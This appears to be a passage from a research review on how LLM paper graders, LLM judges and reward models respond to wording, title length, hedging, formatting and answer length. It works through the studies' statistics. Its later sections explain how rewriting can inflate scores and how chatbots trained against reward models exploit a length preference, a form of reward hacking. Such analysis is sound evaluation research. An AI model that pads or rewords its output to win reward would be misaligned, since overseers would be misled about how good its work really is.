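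Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, gave LLMs full papers and compared the results with ratings of the same papers by human reviewers. The study covers 7,083 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference, each with three to five human reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5 mini rated the papers on a scale from 1 to 10. The analysis of text features used the difference

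D = LLM rating − average human rating

A positive link between a feature and D means that the LLM scored papers with more of that feature higher, relative to the human reviewers. This is a version of the excess association test that uses real reviewers' scores for every paper.

Papers with long titles may differ from those with short titles in many other ways. Qin and colleagues therefore used double machine learning, a method that compares papers with similar characteristics. For each feature, they compared the third of papers with the highest values to the third with the lowest and left out the rest. One set of models estimated e, the chance that a paper with given characteristics belonged to the high group. Another set estimated the value of D to expect for such a paper in the high group (m₁) and in the low group (m₀). Each prediction came from models trained on other papers. The adjusted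 difference is

difference = Σ e(1 − e)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Σ e(1 − e)

with a further correction for errors in the predictions. The weight e(1 − e) is 0.25 for a paper equally likely to be in either group, but less than 0.05 for one with a 95% chance of being in the high group. The result therefore depends mostly on papers that could plausibly have been in either group.

The characteristics included the research area, the number of authors and their institutions. They also included a prediction of the rating human reviewers would give the paper. The prediction came from SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, which Qin and colleagues trained on the papers' titles, abstracts and main text. The next table gives the adjusted differences in rating points. An asterisk marks those that remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

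| Feature | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title length | 0.913\* | 0.828\* | 0.742\* | 0.755\* |
| Abstract length | −0.030 | −0.015 | −0.048 | −0.084\* |
| Average sentence length | 0.055 | 0.082\* | 0.068 | 0.119\* |
| Length of main text | −0.160\* | −0.107\* | −0.062 | −0.069 |

Longer abstracts gave papers no advantage with the LLMs relative to human reviewers. When a model is given the full paper, the abstract is only a small part of the input, so this result does not contradict findings from graders given only the abstract. Longer sentences had a small positive link with scores from all four models, in line with Kousha and Thelwall's results for ChatGPT. Sentence length here was measured in the main text, and the largest difference was only about a tenth of a point.

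The difference for title length is surprisingly large, given how weakly title length is linked to citations. At 0.7 to 0.9 points, it could separate a borderline paper from a clear accept. The four models show the same result, but they don't confirm it independently, because all four comparisons use the same human ratings. If reviewers gave papers with long titles unusually low ratings, D would be higher for every model, even if none of them responded to title length.

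This can happen without any bias on either side, because the LLMs' ratings vary less with quality than the reviewers' do. Suppose an LLM's rating follows the human rating H only partly:

LLM rating = a + bH, so D = a − (1 − b)H

With b = 0.4, papers that human reviewers rate one point lower have a D that is 0.6 points higher. Any feature more common in weak papers will therefore seem to attract generous LLM ratings. The models overrated papers in the reviewers' lowest group by about 2.4 to 3.2 points, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 in the middle group. Qin and colleagues caution that part of this difference comes from the calculation itself, because the human rating both defines the groups and is used to calculate D.

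The SciBERT prediction should reduce this problem, but it explains only 37% of the variation in human ratings. In a robustness check, when SciBERT was given only the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of a text made up of the title, abstract and introduction, the difference for main text length with Claude was −0.489. When it was given the full text, the difference shrank to −0.160. The difference for title length also fell, from 1.107 to 0.913. A better prediction might reduce these differences further, although human ratings would have to differ a great deal to explain the whole title effect on their own.

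Title length may also have been measured wrongly. Qin and colleagues extracted the text from PDFs with a program called GROBID, and if it merged a page header into a title, the title would gain more than 40 characters. ICLR papers have different headers before and after acceptance, so if GROBID made this mistake more often with one header than the other, measured title length would partly indicate whether a paper had been accepted. A simple check would be to repeat the analysis with the titles that authors typed into the submission form and to report the LLM ratings on their own as well as D.

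Results on whole-paper length conflict. *MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 240 papers from 17 research fields, with human reviews from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. LLMs tended to give higher average scores to its longer papers, measured in either tokens or pages, while human scores did not follow the same pattern. In Qin and colleagues' data, however, longer papers had lower LLM ratings relative to human ones.

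The MMReview result is the weaker evidence for a general bias because it comes from graphs of average scores, without a correlation or any adjustment for other differences between papers. The benchmark also mixes venues with very different formats, and longer papers may contain more experiments. But the negative differences in Qin and colleagues' study could arise because reviewers preferred the longer papers and the LLMs' ratings only partly matched that preference.

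Gao and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 on papers with and without their reference lists, since removing the list shortens a paper without changing its research. They conclude that removing references may reduce length bias, but the results are mixed. The model's choices between pairs of papers matched the conference's decisions 66% of the time without references and 57% with them, a difference of about nine pairs out of 96. Removing references slightly lowered its average error when it scored papers after step-by-step reasoning, from 3.74 to 3.70 points, but raised its error when it scored them directly, from 3.26 to 3.37. Reference lists also show how well a paper's authors know earlier work, so even a clear change could not have been attributed to length alone.

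## What happens to the score when only the wording changes

Correlations between readability and LLM scores are calculated across papers that differ in topic and method as well as in prose. Content-preserving rewrites avoid this problem because the same model grades two versions of the same paper. In experiments of this kind on machine-learning papers, making the prose harder or easier to read barely changed the average score, while making the claims more cautious lowered it.

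Experiments that change only the wording need many papers because a model's scores vary even when the text doesn't. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models grade each of 10 papers ten times. Repeated scores of the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 on a ten-point scale for four models, 0.85 for GLM 4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. A half-point difference on a single paper could therefore easily be chance, but the average difference over 500 papers has a standard error of only 0.71 ÷ √500, or about 0.03.

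Rewriting can also introduce unintended edits that change the score. Reber and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing two opposite rewrites, so that a model had rewritten both versions.

### Six ways to rewrite a paper

Li and colleagues used 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in full, changing one of six aspects of the wording at a time, in one direction or the other, which produced 2,880 rewrites. Five models (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5) then graded the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 10 without being told which version they had. The table gives the average change from the original's score.

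| Aspect | One direction | Change | Opposite direction | Change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | More emphasis on reported comparisons | +0.289 | Less emphasis on advantages over other methods | −0.303 | 0.592 |
| Novelty stance | More assertive | +0.187 | More cautious | −0.353 | 0.540 |
| Scope | Broader claims, within the evidence | +0.136 | Claims tied to the settings tested | −0.289 | 0.425 |
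| Contributions | Set out prominently | +0.192 | Worked into the narrative | +0.049 | 0.143 |
| Technical register | More formal | +0.142 | Plainer | +0.034 | 0.108 |
| Linguistic complexity | More sophisticated words and sentences | +0.017 | Simpler words and sentences | +0.006 | 0.011 |

Making the language simpler or more complex barely changed the average score. With the standard review prompt, simpler language raised it by 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.066 to 0.072). An average effect of more than 0.1 points is therefore unlikely for these papers and graders.

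Some differences between graders disappear in the average. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 scored the more complex versions higher than the simpler ones, by 0.23 points when GPT-5.5 wrote them and by 0.14 when Opus 4.8 did. GPT-5 mini scored Opus 4.8's simpler versions 0.17 points higher than its more complex ones. If these graders are about as noisy as most that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested, each gap has a standard error of roughly 0.065. Sonnet 5 may therefore have a real bias toward complex prose, which opposite biases in other graders cancel out in the average.

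Evidence framing and novelty stance had much clearer effects. Li and colleagues counted a rating of 6 or more as a weak recommendation to accept. The share of such ratings was 13 percentage points higher with strong evidence framing than with weak, and 12 points higher with an assertive novelty stance than with a cautious one. Both changes affected the marks for contribution and soundness more than the mark for presentation.

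The novelty result is evidence that an earlier correlation was causal. Kousha and Thelwall had found that ChatGPT scored REF articles about 0.1 points higher when the abstract contained a novelty phrase, but those articles may really have been more novel. Li and colleagues changed the claims but not the research, and the scores still changed, mostly because the cautious versions lost points. The sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable, because the rewriters changed the stance of a whole paper and not just a phrase in its abstract.

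### Telling the grader to ignore presentation

Li and colleagues repeated the reviews with a strict prompt that required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the grader not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The rewrites' average score fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93. The papers' ranking stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 between the two prompts.

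The strict prompt did not make the graders less sensitive to wording. Li and colleagues report that the average effect of a rewrite was close to zero with both prompts (0.003 and 0.020 points), but gains and losses cancel in this average. The gap between opposite versions is more informative. For evidence framing, it rose from 0.46 points with the standard prompt to 0.72 with the strict one, and for novelty stance, from 0.47 to 0.61.

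The gap could be larger for evidence framing because the grader was asked for concrete evidence, which is easier to find when a paper highlights its comparisons. A grader that gives every paper a lower score is not necessarily judging the science more carefully.

The effect of a rewrite also seemed to depend on the paper's original score. With the standard prompt, stronger evidence framing added an average of 1.05 points to papers that a grader had first scored from 1 to 3, but papers first scored from 8 to 10 lost an average of 0.19. Part of this pattern is probably regression to the mean, since a paper whose first score was low by chance will usually score higher the second time, even with the same wording. When Li and colleagues grouped papers by human ratings, which are not affected by random variation in the grader's scores, weaker papers did not consistently gain more.

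### Native-like, non-native-like and hedged prose

Macharla Vasu and colleagues used a larger sample of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, with 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of 21 research areas. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper four times. Two versions imitated experienced writers of academic English, one native and one non-native, and the other two expressed high and low confidence. All four had to be grammatical, keep the same facts and stay about the same length.

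The non-native-like versions used a narrower vocabulary, repeated more stock phrases and varied their sentence structures less, but they contained no mistakes. This makes the experiment very different from the one by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, in which human readers saw noticeably non-standard English.

The table gives the percentage of papers for which each version scored higher. For the remaining papers, the two versions scored the same. The last column is the average score of the confident versions minus that of the hedged ones.

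| Grader | Native-like / non-native-like higher | Confident / hedged higher | Confident minus hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 / 14 | 20 / 8 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 / 21 | 40 / 6 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33 / 32 | 36 / 27 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 | 24 / 19 | 52 / 9 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 VL | 19 / 17 | 36 / 10 | 0.31 |
| GLM 4.7 | 37 / 34 | 55 / 19 | 0.78 |

None of the six graders showed a statistically significant overall preference for native-like or non-native-like prose. However, four gave native-like versions slightly better marks for clarity, where a difference in writing may be relevant.

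The graders showed no preference under the ordinary prompt, but they could distinguish the two versions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked this with 126 papers by instructing the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5's scores then favored the native-like version 6.8 times as often as the non-native-like one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's did so 4.3 times as often.

However, the comparison is a weak test of readability. The native-like versions had an average Gunning Fog index of 17.4, and the non-native-like ones 16.8. Adding one and a half words to the average sentence would make the same 0.6 difference if the share of complex words didn't change. Both versions were very hard to read by the formula's standards.

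Confident wording had a clear effect with every grader. The confident version of a paper outscored the hedged version 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the reverse, depending on the grader. The ratio was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Based on its scores, 21.0% of the papers would have been accepted only in their confident version, compared with 2.8% only in their hedged version.

These ratios are a poor measure of the effect's size because they ignore ties and depend on how noisy the grader is. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest ratio, 1.3, but its average gap was 0.22 points, larger than the 0.14 for GPT-5.5, which had a ratio of 2.7. Gemini's scores vary so much that chance often puts the hedged version ahead.

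### Whether hedging is only a matter of style

The hedged versions contained 13.6 hedges, such as "may" or "suggests", per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. That is far more than most researchers use, so the experiment mainly shows how unusually heavy hedging affects the score.

All six graders scored the hedged versions lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them lower. One possible reason is that the rewriting instructions required removing all references to appendices. An original could still mention a proof or further experiment in an appendix, which might have helped its score. This would not affect comparisons between the confident and hedged versions, since neither had those references.

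Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of hedges from that of boosters, which are words such as "clearly" that express certainty. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three graders, and so did adding boosters to the hedged versions. Removing boosters had a significant effect only with Sonnet 4.6. A program made these edits from word lists and simple rules, so some of the inserted words may have sounded awkward or contradicted the words around them. That could explain the lower scores for added boosters and part of the penalty for added hedges. It is less likely to explain the main result, because a language model wrote the versions used there from start to finish.

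Some hedges changed what the papers claimed. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate their method with passages from their own paper. The original describes a framework that changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content. The hedged version says "while seeking to preserve" it, which reduces a claim of success to a claim of an attempt. The confident rewrites can also shift the meaning. One changed a statement that a rewrite "should preserve" the content to say that it "preserves" it.

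Other hedges added doubt about facts that were already known. In another example, accept and reject decisions were described as "largely balanced" between two versions in the original and "appear to be largely balanced" in the hedged rewrite, even though the authors had counted them. A grader might reasonably mark this down as unclear writing, but it has no reason to conclude that the experiments were less sound.

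AlignScore, a model that estimates whether two texts agree factually, gives a rough measure of how much the content changed. The hedged versions averaged 0.895 against the originals, and the confident versions averaged 0.965. When the researchers removed the hedges and boosters before the comparison, the hedged versions' average rose to 0.935, while the confident versions' stayed at 0.965. The cautious wording therefore accounts for much of the gap, but the hedged versions also seem to differ slightly more from the originals in other ways.

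Comparing strong and weak papers helps show whether the graders were biased or were responding to weaker claims. If they compared the strength of each claim with the evidence, hedging should lower the scores of strong papers more than those of weak ones, because caution is more often appropriate in a weak paper. The results do not show this consistently. Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 44% of accepted papers and 37% of rejected ones, but Gemma 3 did so for 50% and 54%. Acceptance is only a rough guide to how well a paper supports its claims, but the pattern looks more like a general penalty for hedging than a careful check of each claim.

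Confident wording also raised all six graders' marks for soundness, significance and evidence. The graders had the papers' main text and tables, though not the figures or appendices, so they did not have to rely on tone to judge the results. At least part of the hedging penalty is therefore probably spurious. To measure that part, researchers would need to reword only the claims for which experts consider both cautious and confident wording justified. Human reviewers might also penalise heavy hedging, but neither study asked them to grade the rewrites.

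### Polished papers and rephrased titles

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a language model polish human-written ICLR papers paragraph by paragraph, with instructions to change the phrasing and keep the content. When the model had polished 40% of a paper, the average score from an LLM review system rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The system's acceptance threshold was 6, so a gain of 0.25 could matter for a borderline paper.

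Polishing changed vocabulary, sentence length, readability and other features together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Polishing may also have made the papers clearer. The experiment shows that rewording by one model can raise the score another model gives, but not that harder prose raises it.

The same study reports a correlation of 0.19 between Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level and review scores across 200 papers, half written by people and half by a language model. The model's papers had a higher average grade level (13.3 compared with 11.5) and a higher average score (6.21 compared with 5.94). Any other feature that raised the scores of the model's papers would therefore produce a positive correlation between grade level and score.

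The model's papers had a higher grade level because their words were longer. Their sentences were shorter, averaging 9.3 words against 11.8 in the human papers. With those figures, the grade-level formula gives about 2.14 syllables per word for the model's papers and 1.90 for the human ones, if the researchers counted sentences the same way in both calculations. Kousha and Thelwall had similarly found that word length was more consistently associated with ChatGPT's scores than grade level was.

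*TitleTrap* (Du, 2025) tested the effect of title style. A language model wrote 100 abstracts on computer vision and language processing, each with three titles. One title put an invented name before a colon, as in "VisionNet: A Comprehensive Architecture for Visual Recognition", another was a plain description, and the third was a question. GPT-4o and Claude rated all three for clarity, originality and significance and chose the best. When they saw the abstract with the titles, GPT-4o chose the colon title 99% of the time and Claude chose it every time. Without the abstract, GPT-4o chose it 66% of the time and Claude 73%.

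These percentages are weak evidence of how a title affects a paper's score. The models saw the three titles side by side and rated the titles themselves, so choosing a favourite was part of the task. Du's published prompts also label the colon title as option A, and LLM judges can be sensitive to order. In one printed example, the model criticised the plain title for leaving out the system's name, although the benchmark's rules required all three titles to include it, so either the titles were not properly matched or the model misread one.

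Du did not test title length. In the two examples printed in full, the colon title has seven words and the plain title has eight, so a preference for the colon title cannot explain Qin and colleagues' finding on long titles. They found that LLM ratings, relative to human ratings, were 0.7 to 0.9 points higher for papers with long titles.

None of these experiments changed only the length of a title or abstract. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) came closest to testing the effect of adding words without content. It compared two abstracts of the same study, one with an extra analysis and the other with buzzwords at the beginning and end. In all three responses, the model dismissed the buzzwords as distractions, but in two it also missed the extra analysis. The test used only one pair of abstracts, which differed in content as well as wording.

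Researchers could test the effect of title length directly and inexpensively by writing a short and a long title with the same information for each of 100 papers and having a model grade each version separately. If repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the average difference between versions would have a standard error of 0.07, so an effect of 0.7 points would be obvious.

### Why harder prose goes with higher scores when rewriting has little effect

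The experiments appear to conflict with the REF data, in which abstracts that were harder to read tended to have higher ChatGPT scores. The simplest explanation is confounding by topic or method, since ChatGPT may give higher scores to kinds of research that need longer words. Rewriting an abstract doesn't change its topic or method, so the correlation would not appear in the experiments.

The near-zero result for linguistic complexity fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A direct test would compare the readability and scores of REF articles with the same topic and method. Qin and colleagues came closer to this by adjusting for research area, among other characteristics. They still found that LLM ratings, relative to human ones, were slightly higher for papers with longer sentences, by at most 0.12 points.

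Alternatively, the rewrites may have changed readability too little. In the six health and life science subjects with individual scores, grade level had an average correlation of 0.26 with ChatGPT's scores. If harder prose caused the whole correlation and scores have a standard deviation of one point, two versions of a paper one standard deviation apart in readability should differ by 0.26 points.

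If the Gunning Fog index has a standard deviation of about 3 across papers, the difference of 0.6 between the native-like and non-native-like versions is a fifth of a standard deviation. An effect as strong as the REF correlation implies would then change the score by about 0.05 points. That is less than twice the standard error for most of the graders, so the experiment could have missed it.

Li and colleagues' experiment is harder to dismiss, because it made the wording both simpler and more complex and found a score gap of only 0.011 points. If the two versions had differed in complexity by even half a standard deviation, the expected gap would have been 0.13 points. But the study defines complexity by the instructions given to the rewriter, not by a readability score, so it's uncertain how much the versions differed. Rewriting each paper at several measured grade levels would show whether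 complexity affects the score.

The choice of models probably does not explain the conflict. GPT-5 mini was one of the three models whose scores Kousha and Thelwall averaged, and it also graded Li and colleagues' papers. Across both rewriters and both prompts, it scored the simpler versions about 0.11 points higher than the more complex ones. The field might matter more. Both experiments used machine-learning papers, but the REF correlation with grade level was especially strong in clinical medicine, and a grader could treat difficult prose differently in a medical abstract.

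The remaining explanation is that ChatGPT saw only titles and abstracts in the REF study, while the graders in both experiments had the main text. Wording could matter more when a grader has no methods section or tables to examine. But Kousha and Thelwall review studies in which researchers rewrote papers to raise LLM scores, and some succeeded by changing only the abstract of a full paper.

Neither experiment compared grading an abstract alone with grading it alongside the full article. Researchers could do so by rewriting the REF abstracts in simpler and harder prose, keeping length and technical terms the same, and grading each version both ways. If harder prose raised scores only when the abstract stood alone, giving the grader the full article would remove the bias. It might also make the scores less accurate, since ChatGPT has so far matched expert scores better with abstracts than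 with full texts.

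## Length and style in general LLM judges and reward models

Researchers have changed only the length of ordinary chatbot answers in tests where an LLM judge compares two replies to the same question, but none of the experiments on research papers did this. Most judges and reward models in the chatbot tests favour longer answers, but the strength of the preference varies widely between models, and a few show none.

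### Length bias as a gap in accuracy

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, measure length bias by comparing a judge's verdicts with those of human annotators:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

Length bias here is a judge's accuracy when annotators preferred the longer answer minus its accuracy when they preferred the shorter one. A judge that is right 70% of the time in both cases has a bias of 0, and a judge that always picks the longer answer has a bias of 100 percentage points. GPT-4o had a bias of 32.9 points when judging answers to questions about images.

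Overall accuracy can hide a gap like this. Zou and colleagues also measured a bias towards the more informative answer (the one with more explanation, facts or context). GPT-4o was right 85.3% of the time when the more informative answer was better, but only 26.3% of the time when it was worse. Pairs where it was worse made up just 32% of the benchmark, so overall accuracy was still 66.5%. With equal numbers of each kind, it would have been about 56%.

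The informativeness gap fell only from 59.0 to 44.6 points when the researchers used pairs of similar length. Some of the apparent preference for length may therefore be a preference for detail, which is often legitimate but misleads the judge when the details are wrong.

The accuracy gap has two weaknesses as a measure of bias. A judge that ignores length can still have a positive gap if the pairs where the shorter answer is better are harder to judge, for instance because the longer answer contains a subtle error. The gap also relies on the annotators' choices being correct. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 50 of 100 pairs, but the annotators are swayed by length and wrongly choose the longer answer in 10 of the other 50. A perfect judge would agree with them in 50 of the 60 pairs where they chose the longer answer (83%) and in all 40 where they chose the shorter one, so its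 measured length bias would be −17 points.

### From repeated lists to current tests

The best-known early test avoided both problems by adding words without information. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding anything new, and put the rephrased list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the repetitive version. All the judges sometimes failed, though GPT-4 did much better than the others. The judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical, so random choice does not explain the failures.

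A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had trouble telling whether their changes to debating models had improved the arguments or just lengthened them. They ran a tournament in which debaters had to write 100, 200 or 300 words, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The debaters' Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, rose with the word limit. This shows bias less clearly than the repeated lists do, because a debater with 300 words can present more evidence.

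More recent models are harder to fool. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started with pairs of answers that people had already compared. A language model shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one, then a stronger model discarded pairs in which the worse answer no longer seemed worse, leaving 291 of 500 pairs. The table gives the percentage of each judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after this change. The last column is for a similar test that added specific details, numbers and technical terms to the worse answer and removed them from the better one.

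| Judge or reward model | Length | Details and technical terms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 45.5 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 38.2 | 18.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5 | 7.9 |

The two reward models were almost equally accurate on the original pairs in the length test (84.5% and 84.2%), but the first was more than twice as easy to mislead. A developer comparing only their accuracy would miss this difference.

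These percentages probably overstate the effect of length. Shortening the better answer can remove useful content, which narrows the difference in quality even if that answer is still better. Any rewrite would also flip some verdicts by chance, and the test has no neutral rewrite for comparison.

Small open models can be much more vulnerable. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, used a language model to roughly double the length of the worse answer in each pair. The error rate rose from 24.9% to 58.5% for a Llama judge and from 34.7% to 65.7% for a Mistral judge, both worse than chance. Cutting the padded answers back to their original length lowered the error rates to 24.6% and 29.9%. Length is the obvious explanation, but the cut also left some answers unfinished, and any competent judge would mark them down for that.

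### Padding compared with truncation

A judge might prefer longer answers because they are more complete or just because they are longer. *Judging the Judges* tries to separate these explanations with two sets of pairs. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. In the second, a program cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, stopping at the end of a sentence. The longer answer in these pairs is more complete, so a good judge should prefer it.

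For the padded pairs, the score is the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one. It ranges from −1 to +1, and ties count for neither answer.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer (padding) | Chose the complete answer (truncation) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
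| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

The truncation results add little for the first three judges, since a judge that based its choice only on length would also choose the complete answer. They are more informative for GPT-4o and Claude, which preferred complete answers but did not reward padding.

Claude's padding score of −0.12 could easily differ from a neutral judge's by chance, because with 50 pairs each score has a margin of error of up to 0.28. The sign also depended on the prompt. Claude scored +0.06 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and +0.14 when it also asked for marks on five criteria and the judge saw each pair in both orders. In that last set-up, all five judges favoured the longer answer, with scores from +0.14 to +0.56.

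The padding also failed in 16 of the 50 pairs, where the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the original. The study kept these pairs and scored them by which answer was longer. A judge that always chose the expanded version would therefore pick the longer answer 34 times and the shorter one 16 times, for a score of +0.36. Part of the measured preference for length could be a preference for the style of the expanded text.

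Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings, lists and bold type to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. On a subset of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, and those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough, because one annotator was the paper's author and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

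### Ratings of quality that barely follow length

Some LLM judges' scores are only weakly correlated with length. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 answers from 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the answers on five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. One trait, responsiveness, is close to general helpfulness because it covers how well an answer adapts to the user and engages with the request. The judges' responsiveness ratings correlated at no more than 0.16 with an answer's length, formatting or exclamation marks. Length therefore accounted for less than 3% of the variation in these ratings, about the same as in Thelwall and Kurt's ChatGPT scores for journal articles.

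The judges could still have favored longer answers without it showing, if those answers were slightly worse, but length did not predict well which answers they would rate highly.

Contreras averaged the verbosity ratings for each of the 25 models. The judges' averages correlated at 0.87 with the models' average word counts, compared with 0.44 for the human averages. Contreras treats this as length bias in the judges, but verbosity ratings should partly reflect length, and the human averages were noisy, with a reliability of only 0.31. Dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31 gives about 0.79, an estimate of the correlation that perfectly reliable human ratings would show. Most of the gap between judges and people could therefore be due to noise in the human ratings.

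Mohanty, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks*, also found no steady rise in scores with length when they used an open-weight model to mark answers about polymer chemistry from 1 to 7. But they compared different models, and a wordy model that knows little chemistry should get low marks even from a judge biased toward long answers.

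### How a slight preference enters a reward model

A reward model can learn to prefer longer answers from the preference comparisons used to train it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three datasets of such comparisons. The preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (general questions, judged by people), 59.6% in Stack (technical questions, judged by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (conversations, with artificial preferences).

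Training fits the scores so that the predicted chance of choosing an answer matches how often people chose it. Suppose the answers in each pair differ only in length, and people choose the longer one with probability p. The formula for reward models then gives the longer answer a lead of

r(longer) − r(shorter) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

For p = 0.557, the lead is ln(0.557 ÷ 0.443), or about 0.23. Real answers differ in many other ways, but any part of the length preference that those other features don't explain has the same effect. The training objective doesn't distinguish between longer answers chosen for their length and longer answers chosen for their content.

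In Singhal and colleagues' reward models, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD, although longer answers were preferred only 56% to 63% of the time in the data. Part of this increase is automatic. As with essay-scoring programs, predictions vary less than human choices do, so they correlate more strongly with the features they rely on. In WebGPT, a 55.7% preference for longer answers corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11 between being longer and being chosen. The reward model's accuracy of 61.5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.23 between its choices and people's. Dividing 0.11 by 0.23 gives the correlation with length expected from this effect alone, about 0.5, which accounts for most of the rise from 0.11 to 0.72. The comparison is rough, because Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation across eight answers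 to the same prompt, not across pairs.

Direct evidence also shows that the models relied too heavily on length. The models learned little from most training examples, and their scores for the two answers stayed close together. When a model was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, and this caused most of its confident mistakes. Removing the length imbalance from the RLCD data lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62, so the imbalance cannot be the only cause in that dataset.

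### Amplification when another model trains against the score

The larger problem arises when developers use the reward model to train a chatbot. The training raises the average reward but subtracts a penalty, weighted by a number λ, for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(reward ÷ λ)

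Suppose the original answers have normally distributed lengths with a standard deviation of s tokens, and every extra token adds w to the reward. The average length then rises by

increase in length = w × s² ÷ λ

For illustration, suppose the lead of 0.23 comes from answers 100 tokens apart, so w is 0.0023. If the original answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 40, and λ is 0.04 (the value Singhal and colleagues used), the average rises by 0.0023 × 1,600 ÷ 0.04, or 92 tokens. A randomly chosen new answer would then be longer than a randomly chosen original one about 95% of the time, although people preferred the longer answer only 56% of the time. Training raises the average to 192 tokens, a length nobody asked for, because the reward keeps rising with length.

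Singhal and colleagues found that training raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens in WebGPT, from 203 to 257 in Stack and from 59 to 94 in RLCD. With λ tripled, the WebGPT answers averaged only 120 tokens, which is consistent with the formula, where a stronger penalty limits the growth.

To see how much of the higher reward came from length, they compared answers from before and after training within length bands 20 tokens wide. Improvements within the bands made up 2% of the total gain in WebGPT and 27% in RLCD. The rest came from longer answers. In Stack, where answers were already near the length limit, improvements within the bands made up 53%.

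They then replaced the reward model with a score that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. LLM judges preferred the resulting answers to the original chatbot's 56% of the time in WebGPT, 59% in Stack and 64% in RLCD. Training with the real reward models gave 58%, 58% and 63%.

The judges in that comparison may have favoured length too, but that preference probably doesn't explain the whole result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot produced even longer texts in WebGPT and RLCD, yet the judges preferred them only 48% and 52% of the time. Training for length seems to have made answers more descriptive as well as longer.

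These experiments used small models from 2023, and the better reward models in Zhou and colleagues' tests are less sensitive to length. But the mechanism does not depend on model size, and strong enough optimization can amplify any remaining preference for length in the same way.

### Jargon, vagueness and other matched pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, extended this work from length to four other features, including jargon and vagueness, which matter for research writing. They used 100 questions for each feature. Following Reber and colleagues' method, they had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to exaggerate the feature and then to remove it again. Four reward models, three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and people chose between the two rewrites, with three human judgements per pair.

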